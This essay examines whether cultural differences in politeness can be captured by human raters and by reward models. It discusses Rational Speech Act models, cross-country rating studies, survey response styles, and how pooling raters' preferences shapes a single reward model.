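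Watts centred his 2003 account on disagreement, noting that English speakers differ even over the word "polite", which some use for considerate people and others for cold or insincere ones. In the same year, Sara Mills argued in *Gender and Politeness* that descriptions of what women, or the members of a culture, find polite tend to reflect the norms of dominant groups, particularly the middle class. A similar objection could be raised against the Japanese evidence, which Pizziconi notes describes the Tokyo-based standard variety.

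A recent pilot study is consistent with this. In *Evaluation of (im)politeness in intercultural requests in the Myanmar language (speaker's perspective)*, Min Oo and Vaskó (2025) examined how native and non-native speakers of the Myanmar language judged requests made between the two groups. They found no common pattern of judgement, even within a group.

Countries still differ on average. Suppose 70 per cent of raters in one country prefer a softened correction to a blunt one, compared with 50 per cent in another. The 30 per cent in the first country who disagree with the majority haven't misunderstood their own culture, and calling the softened correction that country's norm means siding with the majority.

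### What "the answer is polite" asks of a rater

Most people would probably accept that an answer should be polite, because the theory's most general idea has best survived criticism. This is the idea that people care how others treat them and expect speech to suit the relationship. The more specific claims have held up less well. Indirect wording is not a reliable sign of courtesy, and in some cultures offers and requests do not threaten people's freedom enough to need softening. A rater told only to reward politeness therefore has to rely almost entirely on their own idea of what is polite when choosing between two answers.

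Leech and Larina distinguish two scales of politeness that a rater might use. On the absolute scale, people rank sentences out of context, so "Could you possibly help me?" ranks as more polite than "Can you help me?" On the relative scale, they judge what suits the occasion, and a sentence can be too polite. For example, "Could I possibly interrupt?" may sound sarcastic when said to relatives who are monopolising the conversation. Two raters with the same sense of manners could therefore rank the same pair of answers differently if they used different scales.

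In Japanese, an AI system cannot avoid the relative scale. Even to say what day it is, it must choose among *da*, *desu* and *degozaimasu*, and an instruction to keep a neutral tone doesn't determine which one to use. *Desu* is the obvious choice for a stranger, but a teenager who wants to chat may find it stiff.

The custom of pressing offers on guests, like the Malagasy habit of withholding news, may not carry over to machines. A Chinese or Russian host who insists on a third helping shows warmth partly by going to some trouble for the guest. A chatbot that offers three times to rewrite a letter goes to no comparable trouble, and even a user who values insistent hosts may find it annoying.

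The criterion is most likely to do harm when a model corrects a user. If raters treat softness as politeness, a model may learn to write "You might perhaps want to double-check that date" when the date is wrong. Blum-Kulka's results suggest that neither Israelis nor Americans would necessarily find this the most polite version, because the user has to work out whether there is a mistake. "I think that date is wrong. It was 1967" is still tactful, and the user doesn't have to guess.

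## Can cultural differences be modelled as different weights on the same goals?

Two people may share the goals of telling a listener the truth and not hurting anyone, but weigh them differently, so that one corrects a mistake bluntly and the other gently. If communities differ in the same way, a developer could keep one description of a good answer and adjust a few weights for each community. Psychologists have built a mathematical model of polite speech based on this idea, and one team has used it to compare British and American English.

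### From goals to words

In Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, a speaker tries to be informative, kind and brief. The model belongs to a family called Rational Speech Act models, which turn Grice's reasoning into calculations about what speakers and listeners expect of each other. In its simpler form, each wording w of a fact s has a utility, a number for how well it serves the speaker's goals:

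U(w, s) = a · ln P(s | w) + b · V(w) − C(w)

P(s | w) is the probability that a literal listener, who considers only what the words mean, recovers the truth. Its logarithm is 0 when the listener is certain of the truth and falls as the wording gets vaguer. V(w) is the social value, which measures how good the literal listener will feel about what the words suggest. C(w) is a penalty that rises with length. The weights a and b set how much the speaker cares about information and kindness, respectively.

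The chance of choosing a wording is proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. With two wordings, this gives the same logistic function that developers use to fit reward models, so only the difference in utility matters. (Yoon and colleagues also include a number for how reliably speakers pick the best option, which is 1 in the example below.)

Suppose a draft can only be poor or fair, and it is poor. The speaker can say so or hint at it. The figures here are invented, and the information weight is 1.

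| | "It's poor" | "It could use some work" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a literal listener recovers the truth | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Social value | −2 | 0 |
| Cost | 0 | 0.5 |
| Utility if the kindness weight is 0.2 | −0.62 | −1.70 |
| Chance of choosing it | 75% | 25% |
| Utility if the kindness weight is 1 | −2.22 | −1.70 |
| Chance of choosing it | 37% | 63% |

Raising the kindness weight from 0.2 to 1 lowers the utility of "It's poor" and leaves the hint's utility unchanged, so the hint becomes the more likely choice even though the speaker's opinion of the draft is the same.

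A more sophisticated listener infers the speaker's opinion from how often speakers would use the same words about a poor draft and about a fair one. With a kindness weight of 0.2, the formula gives speakers a 25 per cent chance of saying "It could use some work" about a poor draft and a 76 per cent chance about a fair one. If both kinds of draft are equally common, a listener who hears this should put the chance that the draft is poor at 25 per cent. With a kindness weight of 1, speakers say it about poor drafts 63 per cent of the time and about fair drafts 94 per cent of the time, so the listener should put that chance at 40 per cent.

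If a speaker from a community that gives kindness more weight hints at a draft's flaws to a listener from a community that gives it less, the listener will be too optimistic about the draft.

### The wish to look good

Yoon and colleagues tested their model on 202 people in the United States. In each scenario, someone who had made or performed something, such as a poem, asked a speaker for an opinion on it. Participants learned that the speaker privately gave it between zero and three hearts and wanted to be informative, kind, or both. They then chose what the speaker would say, combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

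When the work was bad and the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind, participants often chose indirect criticism such as "It wasn't terrible". A model with only the information and kindness goals explained 92 per cent of the variation in people's choices but missed this preference. To capture it, Yoon and colleagues had to add another goal, self-presentation, which is the speaker's wish to be seen by the listener as caring about both honesty and feelings. The full model explained 97 per cent of the variation and still did better than the simpler one after a penalty for its extra flexibility.

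In the full model, the weight on kindness was 0.02 when the speaker's goal was to be informative and 0.31 when it was to be kind. Both weights came from the same participants, so a weight reflects the situation as well as people's general habits. Researchers comparing communities have to make sure that people in each one understand the situation in the same way.

Yoon and colleagues suggest that cultures could differ in these weights, in how much a given judgement pleases or hurts the listener, and in how kind listeners expect speakers to be. They also imagine a group that becomes overly critical because everyone in it wants to look honest. They tested none of this, because all their participants were in one country.

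### What British and American speakers mean by "quite"

*Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (Machino, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) studied five words or phrases that adjust the strength of a description: "slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very" and "extremely". An American who calls a talk "quite boring" may mean very boring, while a Briton may mean only somewhat boring. The two might understand the word "quite" differently, or the American might be allowing for British understatement.

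In the first experiment, 23 people from the UK and 26 from the US read short scenes in which someone used one of the five modifiers with a word such as "helpful" or "boring". In one scene, Amy thanks Lisa for baking tips and says, "You've been very helpful." Participants marked on a slider how helpful Amy found the tips, and also rated versions without "very". Both groups put the five modifiers in the same order of strength. British participants took "very" to be stronger than Americans did. They also took "quite" to be weaker, but only with negative descriptions such as "boring". The groups did not differ reliably on the other three.

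In the second experiment, with 19 British and 20 American participants, the narrator, who has no reason to spare Lisa's feelings, gave the description instead of Amy. The difference for "very" disappeared, but the one for "quite" remained, which suggests that "quite" has a different literal meaning in the two countries.

In the third experiment, 40 people from the two countries rated how polite the remarks in the first experiment were. These ratings helped predict how strongly people had understood the remarks. But the differences between the British and American ratings did not explain the differences in interpretation.

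Machino and colleagues then fitted the simpler model, without self-presentation, to the first experiment. It had 15 parameters: 12 for the literal meanings, one for the penalty for adding a word, and one each for the weights on information and kindness. They used the politeness ratings as the social value. Nine versions of the model let different parameters vary between the countries.

They compared the versions using AIC and BIC, two standard measures that add a penalty for each parameter to the size of a model's errors, so lower scores are better. The penalty per parameter is 2 points under AIC and, with this much data, about 8 under BIC.

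| What can differ between the countries | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 22,530 | 22,622 |
| Weight on kindness | 16 | 22,532 | 22,629 |
| Weight on information | 16 | 22,520 | 22,618 |
| Cost | 16 | 22,529 | 22,627 |
| Cost and weight on information | 17 | 22,507 | 22,611 |
| Meaning of "quite" | 17 | 22,485 | **22,590** |
| Meaning of "very" | 17 | 22,489 | 22,593 |
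| All the literal meanings | 27 | 22,491 | 22,656 |
| Everything | 30 | **22,448** | 22,631 |

The version in which everything differs between countries has the best AIC, while the version in which only the meaning of "quite" differs has the best BIC. Machino and colleagues emphasise the AIC result and conclude that the countries differ both in what the words mean and in how people weigh information and cost. This conclusion has less support under BIC, where the version in which everything differs does slightly worse than the version with no differences. Letting both cost and the information weight differ improves on the version with no differences under both measures. The nine versions do not include the obvious compromise, in which only these two weights and the meaning of "quite" differ.

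Machino and colleagues also took the version of the model in which all parameters differ between the two countries and gave both countries the same cost parameter or the same information weight. The errors rose noticeably in both cases, but the other parameters were kept fixed, and adjusting them might have reversed some of the increase.

Letting the weight on kindness differ between the countries did not reduce the model's errors, and removing the kindness term altogether made almost no difference. This is a problem for a model of politeness, but it doesn't show that Britons and Americans care equally about being kind. Machino and colleagues suspect that the politeness ratings also picked up other things, such as sarcasm and exaggeration, and that a single weight for each country hid differences within it. The task may also have contributed, because people need much less tact to say how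 exhausted they are than to comment on a friend's bad poem.

### Different weights can produce the same words

Even when the model fits well, it may not show why people speak as they do. In the draft example, speakers with a kindness weight of 1 chose the hint 63 per cent of the time. Speakers with a kindness weight of 0.2 would do the same if "It's poor" had a social value of −10 instead of −2, because the formula multiplies the two numbers. So we can't tell from word choice alone whether people in one community care more about feelings, or care no more than anyone else but find plain criticism more hurtful.

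Lumer and Buschmeier (2022) encountered this problem in a German study, *Modeling Social Influences on Indirectness in a Rational Speech Act Approach*. They asked 84 people what a speaker really thought of, for example, a listener's cake after telling the listener it was *gut* ("good"). Participants guessed an average of 3.3 hearts out of five when the listener was a close friend and 2.6 when the listener was a dreaded boss.

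Lumer and Buschmeier modelled the effect of the relationship in two ways. In the first version, the relationship changed how the speaker divided a total weight of 1 between information and kindness. The estimated weight on information was 0.45 with the friend and 0.22 with the boss. In the second, the weights stayed the same and the relationship changed how much social value a good opinion had. Both versions predicted the answers about equally well, so the study couldn't establish which was right. The first version did worst with the dreaded boss, where its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average answer every time. Such models may therefore work poorly in communities where rank matters a great deal.

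### Habits and rules

In the model, a speaker usually has to give up something to be polite, such as accuracy or brevity. But a Japanese speaker who chooses between *da* and *desu* at the end of "Today is Saturday" conveys the same information with either ending, so the weight on information cannot affect the choice. If Ide is right that much politeness consists of recognising one's place, a large part of it involves no trade-off between kindness and truth.

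A modeller could still make *desu* almost certain by giving *da* a very low social value when the listener is a professor. Defenders of Brown and Levinson have similarly set power and distance permanently high for Japanese. The linguist Terkourafi (2024), in *Reconfiguring the strategic/non-strategic binary in im/politeness research*, accepts that this predicts the right forms but objects that it misses how people hear them. Listeners don't notice a polite form they expect, but they infer something about the speaker's intentions from one they don't expect. She argues that the full model of Yoon and colleagues has the same weakness, because its polite speakers always work out what the listener will think of them, whereas people often just say what is usual.

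Terkourafi also thinks that cost should depend on both habit and length. To sound polite, speakers of Standard Greek often add an ending meaning "little" to words such as "receipt". Speakers of Cypriot Greek use these endings less and may find the mainland habit affected or hypocritical. In her account, frequent use makes a polite phrase easier to understand, which lowers its cost. A model could include this as a difference in cost between the two varieties, so her criticism partly supports the idea of local parameters.

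Some experimental evidence suggests that habit influences which forms people use. In *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness*, participants used an artificial language in which the most successful form was not always the most common. They favoured the successful form but still drifted towards the usage they had recently seen. A model of politeness may therefore need a term for what other people usually say, as well as terms for the speaker's goals.

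Ritual refusals are harder to model with different weights. In Gu's example, a Chinese guest declines a dinner invitation twice and then accepts. We could say that modesty outweighs information only in the first two replies. But we would be choosing the weights to fit the custom, so they would not explain it.

We could tell a rule from a trade-off by making politeness take more effort. If *desu* is part of a trade-off, students should drop it more often when they are rushing to type a message to a professor. If they keep it however rushed they are, a rule is probably the better description.

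### One formula with local weights

If the model were right, it would allow a compromise between a universal rating standard and a separate one for every community. Raters everywhere could score how informative, kind and brief an answer is, and developers could combine the three scores using local weights. This would be a smaller change than training a separate reward model for each group.

There is still little evidence that cultural differences can be modelled as different weights on the same goals. Even between Britain and the United States, which share a language and much else, the clearest difference was in the meaning of one word. More distant communities may differ in their reasons as well as their weights. *Politeness in power-asymmetrical e-mail requests of Korean and American corporate employees* found that Korean and American employees had different reasons for how they worded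 their requests, and so did two groups of Koreans with different amounts of intercultural experience. The weights also describe only how people choose their own words, and what they want to hear from an AI would have to be measured separately.

Developers would also have to get a language model to adopt the weights they chose. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave language models scenarios from the study by Yoon and colleagues and estimated the weights from the models' answers. Instructions to be informative or kind changed the weights in broadly the expected directions, but much more sharply than they had for people. The researchers also trained two open models on two sets of feedback. The set that emphasised helpfulness and harmlessness led to a higher weight on kindness than the set that emphasised truthfulness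 and following instructions. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback, so ratings from a new group of people might move a model only part of the way towards that group's weights.

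## Do raters from different countries judge the same answer differently?

Several teams have now asked people in more than one country to judge what AI systems write.

Two raters who give an answer different scores may disagree about it, or they may use the scale differently. Suppose one rater gives a blunt correction 2 out of 7 and another gives it 4. The first may mind bluntness more, or both may dislike the correction equally and the second may avoid very low scores. A developer who can't tell these cases apart might adjust a model to suit a cultural difference that doesn't exist.

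### Disagreement between countries

In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) tested whether people in 12 countries agree on when an AI system has misbehaved. They recruited five raters for each country, including Nigeria, Pakistan, France and the United States. Each rater read 31 short cases and said whether the AI showed a particular fault, partly showed it, or did not show it. The six faults included political bias, stereotyping and encouraging a user's delusions.

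The cases tested 11 questions about where a fault begins. One was whether helping with a practical task endorses the belief behind it. In a case set in the Philippines, the user suspects *usog*, an illness that folk belief attributes to a stranger's attention. The assistant names medical causes first but agrees to help log a visit alongside the symptoms. Raters had to decide whether the log made the belief seem credible.

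The 60 raters gave 1,860 judgements. The most common answer was the same in every country on only one of the 11 questions. Ayad and colleagues report directly opposed answers on four questions, but the true number may be higher, because eight questions drew all three possible answers according to one of their chart captions. Raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were the strictest about stereotypes, while raters in all 12 countries tended to be lenient about delusions.

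These results are weaker evidence of cultural difference than they seem. A language model wrote the cases and adapted them to each country, so raters in Nigeria and Germany never judged the same text. If their answers differed, the cause could be the raters or the text. The model also wrote a short justification for each possible answer, which may have influenced the raters. All the cases were in English, although many of the raters probably speak another language at home.

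Five raters are also too few to show what most people in a country think. Each question had about three cases, so a country's answer rests on about 14 judgements. Suppose that in all 12 countries, 60 per cent of people would say the AI had misbehaved and 40 per cent would say it had not. If each country supplied 15 independent judgements, any one country would have a 21 per cent chance of producing a "no" majority. The chance that at least one of the 12 would do so is 94 per cent, so researchers could easily find opposed majorities in countries whose people did not differ.

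Ayad and colleagues also gave the cases to four language models to see which could stand in for human judges. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The two best models scored about 0.63 against the most common human answer. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, gave that answer 68 per cent of the time. The models' answers varied less from country to country than people's did. The models matched people best in countries where the raters agreed with one another, such as Nigeria. Where raters disagree, a model may score poorly partly because there is no clear answer to match.

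In a larger project, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) let people start their own conversations. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The samples from the United Kingdom and the United States roughly matched the census for age, gender and ethnicity, and quotas elsewhere gave the world's regions similar numbers of participants.

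Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to have six conversations with language models: two about anything, two that reflected the participant's values, and two about something that people in their community disagree on. Up to four of 21 models replied to the opening message. The participant rated each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see.

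The models' ranking depended on where the raters came from. Llama 7B fell seven places among participants from Asia, while Mistral 7B rose seven places among those from Africa. But the ranking also changed considerably between random samples of 100 people, so chance may account for some of these shifts. People in different regions also raised different subjects. Participants in the United States, for example, asked about abortion more often than those in any other region. A model could therefore rank lower in a region because it handles the subjects people there often raise badly, even if people everywhere would judge any given reply the same way.

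Raters can also prefer the same answer without sharing norms. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) reports a survey in which people chose between statements of a story's moral. When both morals were written by humans, raters reliably favoured the one from their own culture. But they preferred morals written by a language model to human ones in every condition tested.

### Disagreement inside countries

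Raters from the same country judged identical cases in *CuBEs* and often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.54 in Nigeria and 0.52 in Egypt, but only 0.15 in the United Kingdom and 0.10 in France. French raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, so it makes little sense to speak of a French view of these cases.

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a study of answers for children, had a similar result. In each of four countries, three local raters compared the answers of two models. Raters in all four countries preferred the same model overall, but their agreement with one another varied. The paper concludes that there is no single cultural gold standard, even within a country.

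The best estimate of how much nationality matters comes from an older study, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), in which 4,309 people in 21 countries rated how offensive social media comments were. Each person rated 40 comments in English, and at least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment. Because people in every region judged the same text, the study avoids the main problem with *CuBEs*.

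On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the region that included China. Of the 28 possible pairs of regions, 25 differed by more than chance would explain. Davani and colleagues gave half the raters a definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were somewhat smaller among these raters but did not disappear, so clearer instructions may reduce such differences without eliminating them.

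Differences between individuals were much larger, accounting for 39.5 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 2.9 per cent for country and 0.7 per cent for region. The rest presumably reflects the comments themselves and chance. Country and region together account for about 8 per cent of the variation between raters. A developer who knows only a rater's country can therefore predict very little about how that person will score a comment.

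The raters also answered a questionnaire about six kinds of moral concern. Two of these, avoiding harm to others and avoiding bodily or spiritual degradation, partly explained the differences between regions. People who were more concerned about harm than others in their own country tended to give higher scores. A country's average concern had no clear effect, although 21 countries are too few to rule out an effect.

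Participants in PRISM also disagreed as individuals. Several opened with almost the same question, such as "Does God exist?", but preferred different replies. Even the most popular model in the United States received the highest opening score in only 45 per cent of the conversations where it appeared. This is still well above chance, because it was competing with up to three other models.

### How much of the evidence concerns tact?

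These studies provide little evidence about how directly an AI should correct someone or how much information it should volunteer. None of the six faults in *CuBEs* concerns manners, and Ayad and colleagues leave politeness for later work. Davani and colleagues studied rudeness in the form of insults and abuse on social media, but raters who agree that a slur is offensive can still disagree about whether "That date is wrong" is too blunt.

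PRISM's participants rated whole replies, so tact could have affected their scores. But Kirk and colleagues steered most conversations towards values and controversy. They also told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings. This was sensible for their purposes, but it removed much of the variation in how much information the replies contained. The dataset therefore can't show whether raters in some countries want fuller answers than raters in others.

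Across all the PRISM replies, longer ones scored higher, even within the length limit, and so did those that ended with a question such as "Would you like to know more?" Refusals scored much lower, and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered scores a little. But these features of style explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores, and the analysis did not test whether their effects differed between countries.

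One recent study does concern tact. Zhong and Hachisuka (2026), in *PragAlign*, tested a system that drafts replies to messages. They wrote ten scenarios in matching Chinese and Japanese versions, each specifying details such as the relationship between the two people, who else would read the reply, and how urgent it was. A language model drafted three replies to each:

- The first came from the model without special instructions.
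- The second came after a general instruction to consider relationship, channel and tone.
- The third came from the new system, PragAlign, which first sorts what it knows about the situation from what it doesn't, and may ask the user one question.

Nine native Chinese speakers ranked the Chinese replies from most to least appropriate, and three native Japanese speakers ranked the Japanese ones. The table gives the average rank, so lower is better.

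| Reply | Chinese raters | Japanese raters |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 2.31 | 1.87 |
| General instruction | 2.08 | 2.17 |
| PragAlign | 1.61 | 1.97 |

The Chinese raters clearly preferred PragAlign, while the differences among the Japanese averages could easily be chance. The two groups chose the same winner in five of the ten scenarios, but groups choosing at random among three replies would match at least that often about one time in five, so this isn't strong evidence of shared taste. With only three Japanese raters, it isn't strong evidence of different taste either.

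In their explanations, the groups tended to agree about how a reply handled facts and commitments, but they diverged over brevity, boundaries and how much to explain, which are matters of informativeness and tact. We would expect this if people share a concern for accuracy but hold different norms about how much to say. But each group read replies in its own language, so they may have disagreed just because the Japanese wording was better or worse than the Chinese. The replies were also messages from one person to another, not a machine's answers to the rater.

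The direct evidence on tact in these studies consists of 120 rankings by 12 people. The larger studies make it plausible that people in the same country disagree about tact as well, but none of them measured it.

### Habits in using a scale

Survey researchers have long known that people have response styles, habits of answering in a certain way whatever the question. Some people favour the ends of a scale and others the middle. Some agree with most statements, a habit called acquiescence.

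People in different countries use rating scales differently. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) cites earlier studies that found more answers at the ends of the scale in Latin America and more in the middle in East Asia. Countries within Europe also differ. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of European attitudes to family, cites research that found more acquiescence (a tendency to agree with survey statements) in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England.

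In *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, Smith, Vignoles and colleagues measured both habits among 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. Participants rated how much they agreed with 19 statements, nine of which were worded in the opposite direction to the other ten. Someone who agrees that people can change their most basic qualities, and also that they can't, is probably agreeing out of habit.

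About a quarter of the variation in each habit was between cultural groups, and the rest was between individuals within them. This is more than the 8 per cent in the study of offensive comments. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and tasks, but it suggests that cultures may differ more in how they use a scale than in what they find offensive. Davani and colleagues also had raters use a scale, so response styles could explain some of the regional differences they found.

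Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, was stronger in groups whose culture favours harmony, similarity to others and openness to influence. Smith and colleagues also examined questions in which people read a description of someone and said how similar that person was to them. On these questions, acquiescence was strongest in groups that value self-reliance and consistency. Extreme answering was more stable, as people who gave many extreme answers to one kind of question tended to do the same on the other.

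People may also agree out of courtesy to the person asking. Many Aboriginal Australians say "yes" for this reason, and may do so without understanding the question. Linguists call this gratuitous concurrence. Eades (2016) notes in *Judicial understandings of Aboriginality and language use* that written reports of it go back to the mid-1800s, and that it makes many Aboriginal people suggestible in police interviews and in court. According to *Dr Diana Eades*, a University of New England profile, a 2022 Federal Court case was the first to recognise it in civil law.

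A fluent speaker may still follow this practice. In 1995, a Queensland court considered the appeal of an Aboriginal teenager who had confessed in a police interview. One of the judges who rejected it found that the teenager had no difficulty speaking or understanding English. Eades replies that a person's grammar and vocabulary can be close to general Australian English while their habits of conversation remain Aboriginal. Companies that select raters with an English test face the same problem, because the test is unlikely to show what a rater means by "yes".

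An online form puts much less pressure on people than a police interview, so gratuitous concurrence (saying yes to a question whatever one actually thinks) may be rare among raters. But raters depend on the company for work, and "Was this answer helpful?" is easy to say yes to. A developer could check by also asking some raters whether the same answer was unhelpful and seeing whether they say yes again.

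A different problem arises because people judge by comparison with those around them. Suppose shop assistants are very formal in one town and casual in another. People in both towns could want the same formality from a chatbot, yet those in the formal town might rate the same reply as less polite because they compare it with what they hear every day.

Heine, Lehman and colleagues, in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, called this the reference-group effect. Experts they consulted agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, but surveys comparing the two did not show this difference. When the researchers changed the group people compared themselves with, the expected difference grew. They also found larger differences between people of different cultural backgrounds in one country than between people in different countries,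 perhaps because people in one country shared a standard of comparison. The effect's importance is still open to debate. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* re-examines it with data from two large international surveys and describes it as widely discussed but under-examined.

The language of the questionnaire also affects how people answer. In 2006, Harzing reported that people chose more middle answers on English questionnaires and more extreme ones in their native language. People with better English gave more extreme answers, so some people with weaker English may have chosen the middle because they were unsure of the wording. Other research by Harzing and colleagues found smaller differences between countries when everyone answered in English. *CuBEs*, PRISM and the study of offensive comments all used English, so they left out people who don't speak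 it and may understate how much countries differ.

### When the average picks the less popular answer

Response styles can change which answer wins. Suppose raters score two answers, A and B, from 1 to 7.

| | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of raters | 4 | 5 |
| 30% of raters | 7 | 3 |
| Average | 4.9 | 4.4 |

Answer A has the higher average score, although 70 per cent of raters prefer B. Raters who prefer A score the two answers four points apart, while those who prefer B score them only one point apart, so each rater in the minority affects the difference in averages four times as much.

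Whether this is a mistake depends on why the minority's scores are so far apart, which can't be determined from the scores alone. If these raters come from a place where people use the whole scale, their preference may be no stronger than anyone else's, and B should probably win. But if B contains a remark that humiliates them, while the majority barely notice the difference between the answers, a developer could reasonably choose A.

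Researchers often try to remove response styles by standardising the scores. They subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores, which corrects for generosity. To correct for a tendency to give extreme scores, they may also divide the result by the rater's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. The results for the example follow, with each rater's average and spread calculated from only these two answers.

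| Method | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | 4.9 | 4.4 | A |
| Subtract each rater's average | 0.25 | −0.25 | A |
| Also divide by each rater's spread | −0.4 | 0.4 | B |
| Count which answer each rater prefers | 30% | 70% | B |

Correcting for generosity alone doesn't change the winner, because the minority's scores are still further apart. Correcting for spread does change it, but treats every rater's preference as equally strong. If B really humiliated the minority, this correction would hide it. Smith et al. and Harzing et al. both warn that standardising can remove real differences along with response styles.

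A milder remedy is to use a wider scale. Harzing and colleagues compared two surveys of students in 16 countries, one with five-point scales and a later one with seven-point scales. Middle answers fell from 21 to 13 per cent, though most of this is arithmetic, since the middle is one option in five on the first scale and one in seven on the second. Differences between countries in how often people gave middle or extreme answers also became smaller. But the first survey was of undergraduates and the second of MBA students, and some of the questions differed, so the wider scale may not explain all of the change. A wider scale also doesn't prevent people from agreeing with every statement.

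### Paired choices and anchors

Asking raters which of two answers they prefer avoids most of these habits. A rater who never gives less than a 3 still has to choose one answer, and there is no statement to agree with. Harzing and colleagues had students choose and rank the best three of seven solutions to a workplace problem. Earlier research had found some of the students' countries to be culturally similar, such as Canada, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. These countries grouped together more clearly in the rankings than when students rated work values on a scale. But the two tasks asked about different things, which may partly explain the clearer grouping.

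Ouyang and colleagues fitted InstructGPT's reward model to rankings, so differences in how generously raters used a scale should have had little effect on it. Such differences in response style matter more in evaluations that average scores and in studies that compare those averages between countries. Rankings still reflect differences in raters' norms, and a reward model fitted to them will mostly learn the majority's preferences.

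Paired choices also don't show whether a rater found both answers rude or both excellent, so a community could dislike everything a model writes and still supply usable preference pairs. Nor do they show how strongly raters felt. Kirk and colleagues chose a slider for PRISM partly to record that strength of feeling, and accepted that its scores would be harder to compare between people.

A third approach is to have everyone score the same examples first. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed this for surveys in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* and called the examples anchoring vignettes. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what their government did, then had them rate hypothetical people on the same scale. Because everyone read the same descriptions, differences in these ratings could show who used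 the scale more generously.

Before the correction, people in China appeared to feel they had more say than people in Mexico, but afterward the order reversed. Harvard IQSS's *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* explains that the Chinese respondents had lower standards for what counts as having a say. The method has also been checked against a physical measurement, eyesight. Chinese respondents reported better eyesight than Slovakian ones, but an eye chart showed the reverse, and so did the vignette-corrected answers.

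Developers could do something similar by having every rater score the same ten replies. If raters in one country score all ten about a point higher than raters elsewhere, the developer could subtract a point from those raters' other scores. This works if people everywhere see the same level of politeness in the ten replies and differ only in the number they give it. That assumption is reasonable for eyesight, where a description such as "cannot read a newspaper" states a fact, but it may be false for politeness. If raters in one country score a blunt reply lower because they find it ruder, the correction will remove the difference the developer wanted to measure.

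No single method solves all these problems, but combining them can narrow down the cause. If raters in two countries give different scores but make the same paired choices, they probably use the scale differently. If they consistently choose different answers from the same pairs, they probably disagree about which answers are better. This comparison would require far more than five raters in each country, all reading the same text in a language they know well.

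### Who the raters are

The public knows little about where laboratories now recruit their raters. OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT cover only 19 people and are more than four years old. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues criticised existing feedback datasets for using small or biased samples from narrow groups of crowdworkers or technology communities, and for giving little information about the participants.

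Davani and colleagues say that a disproportionate share of the people who label data online live in the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Cost may be one reason. Ayad and colleagues paid raters the standard local rate on their platform, which was $5 an hour in India, $7 in Nigeria and $15 in Germany. A company that wants many ratings in English can save a lot of money by choosing where to hire.

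A rater pool can misrepresent Western users too, though critics often worry that AI systems impose Western norms. Davani and colleagues compared their raters' judgements with those of Perspective API, a commercial tool that detects toxic comments. The tool agreed best with raters from Latin America and Arab countries, and worst with those from Oceania and the region that included China. Its low agreement with North Americans concerned the researchers, who assumed that its main users were North American websites. They suggest that the tool's makers may have relied on workers from the Global South. But the tool also tends to give high scores, as raters in Latin America and Arab countries do, which could explain some of the match.

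The make-up of a rater pool also matters within a country. Kirk and colleagues used their American data to simulate groups of 100 people choosing one model for everyone. All-male groups tended to choose a model that the population liked less than the one a representative group chose. All-white groups did at least as well for the population on average, but left non-white participants worse off.

Laboratories' raters also work under different conditions from the people in these studies. PRISM's participants received no guidelines on what makes a good reply, whereas OpenAI's contractors had detailed instructions. OpenAI also selects raters partly for agreement with its researchers, which is likely to exclude some applicants whose norms differ from the researchers'. So even if a company recruits in 20 countries, its raters may judge answers much as its own staff would.

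## What does one reward model learn from raters with different norms?

Raters may disagree about how bluntly to correct someone, but a company usually trains one reward model on all their choices. That model gives each answer to a prompt a single score.

### From 62 per cent to 99 per cent

Suppose a user gets a date wrong and raters compare two corrections. The direct one is "That date is wrong. It was 1967." The softened one is "I may be mistaken, but I think it was 1967." Seventy per cent of raters choose the direct answer with probability 0.8, and the other 30 per cent choose it with probability 0.2. These figures are invented. The pooled rate is

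0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

r(direct) − r(softened) = ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.49

A reward model fitted only to the larger group would give a gap of 1.39, and one fitted only to the smaller group would give a gap of −1.39. A gap of 0.49 represents a mild preference for directness that neither group has.

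The developer then trains a language model to earn high scores, minus a penalty for departing from its starting behaviour. With two possible answers, the best result the language model can reach is

new odds of the direct answer = starting odds × e^(score gap / penalty weight)

If the language model starts out giving each answer half the time and the penalty weight is 0.1, the new odds of the direct answer are e^4.9, or about 134 to 1, so the model gives it 99.3 per cent of the time.

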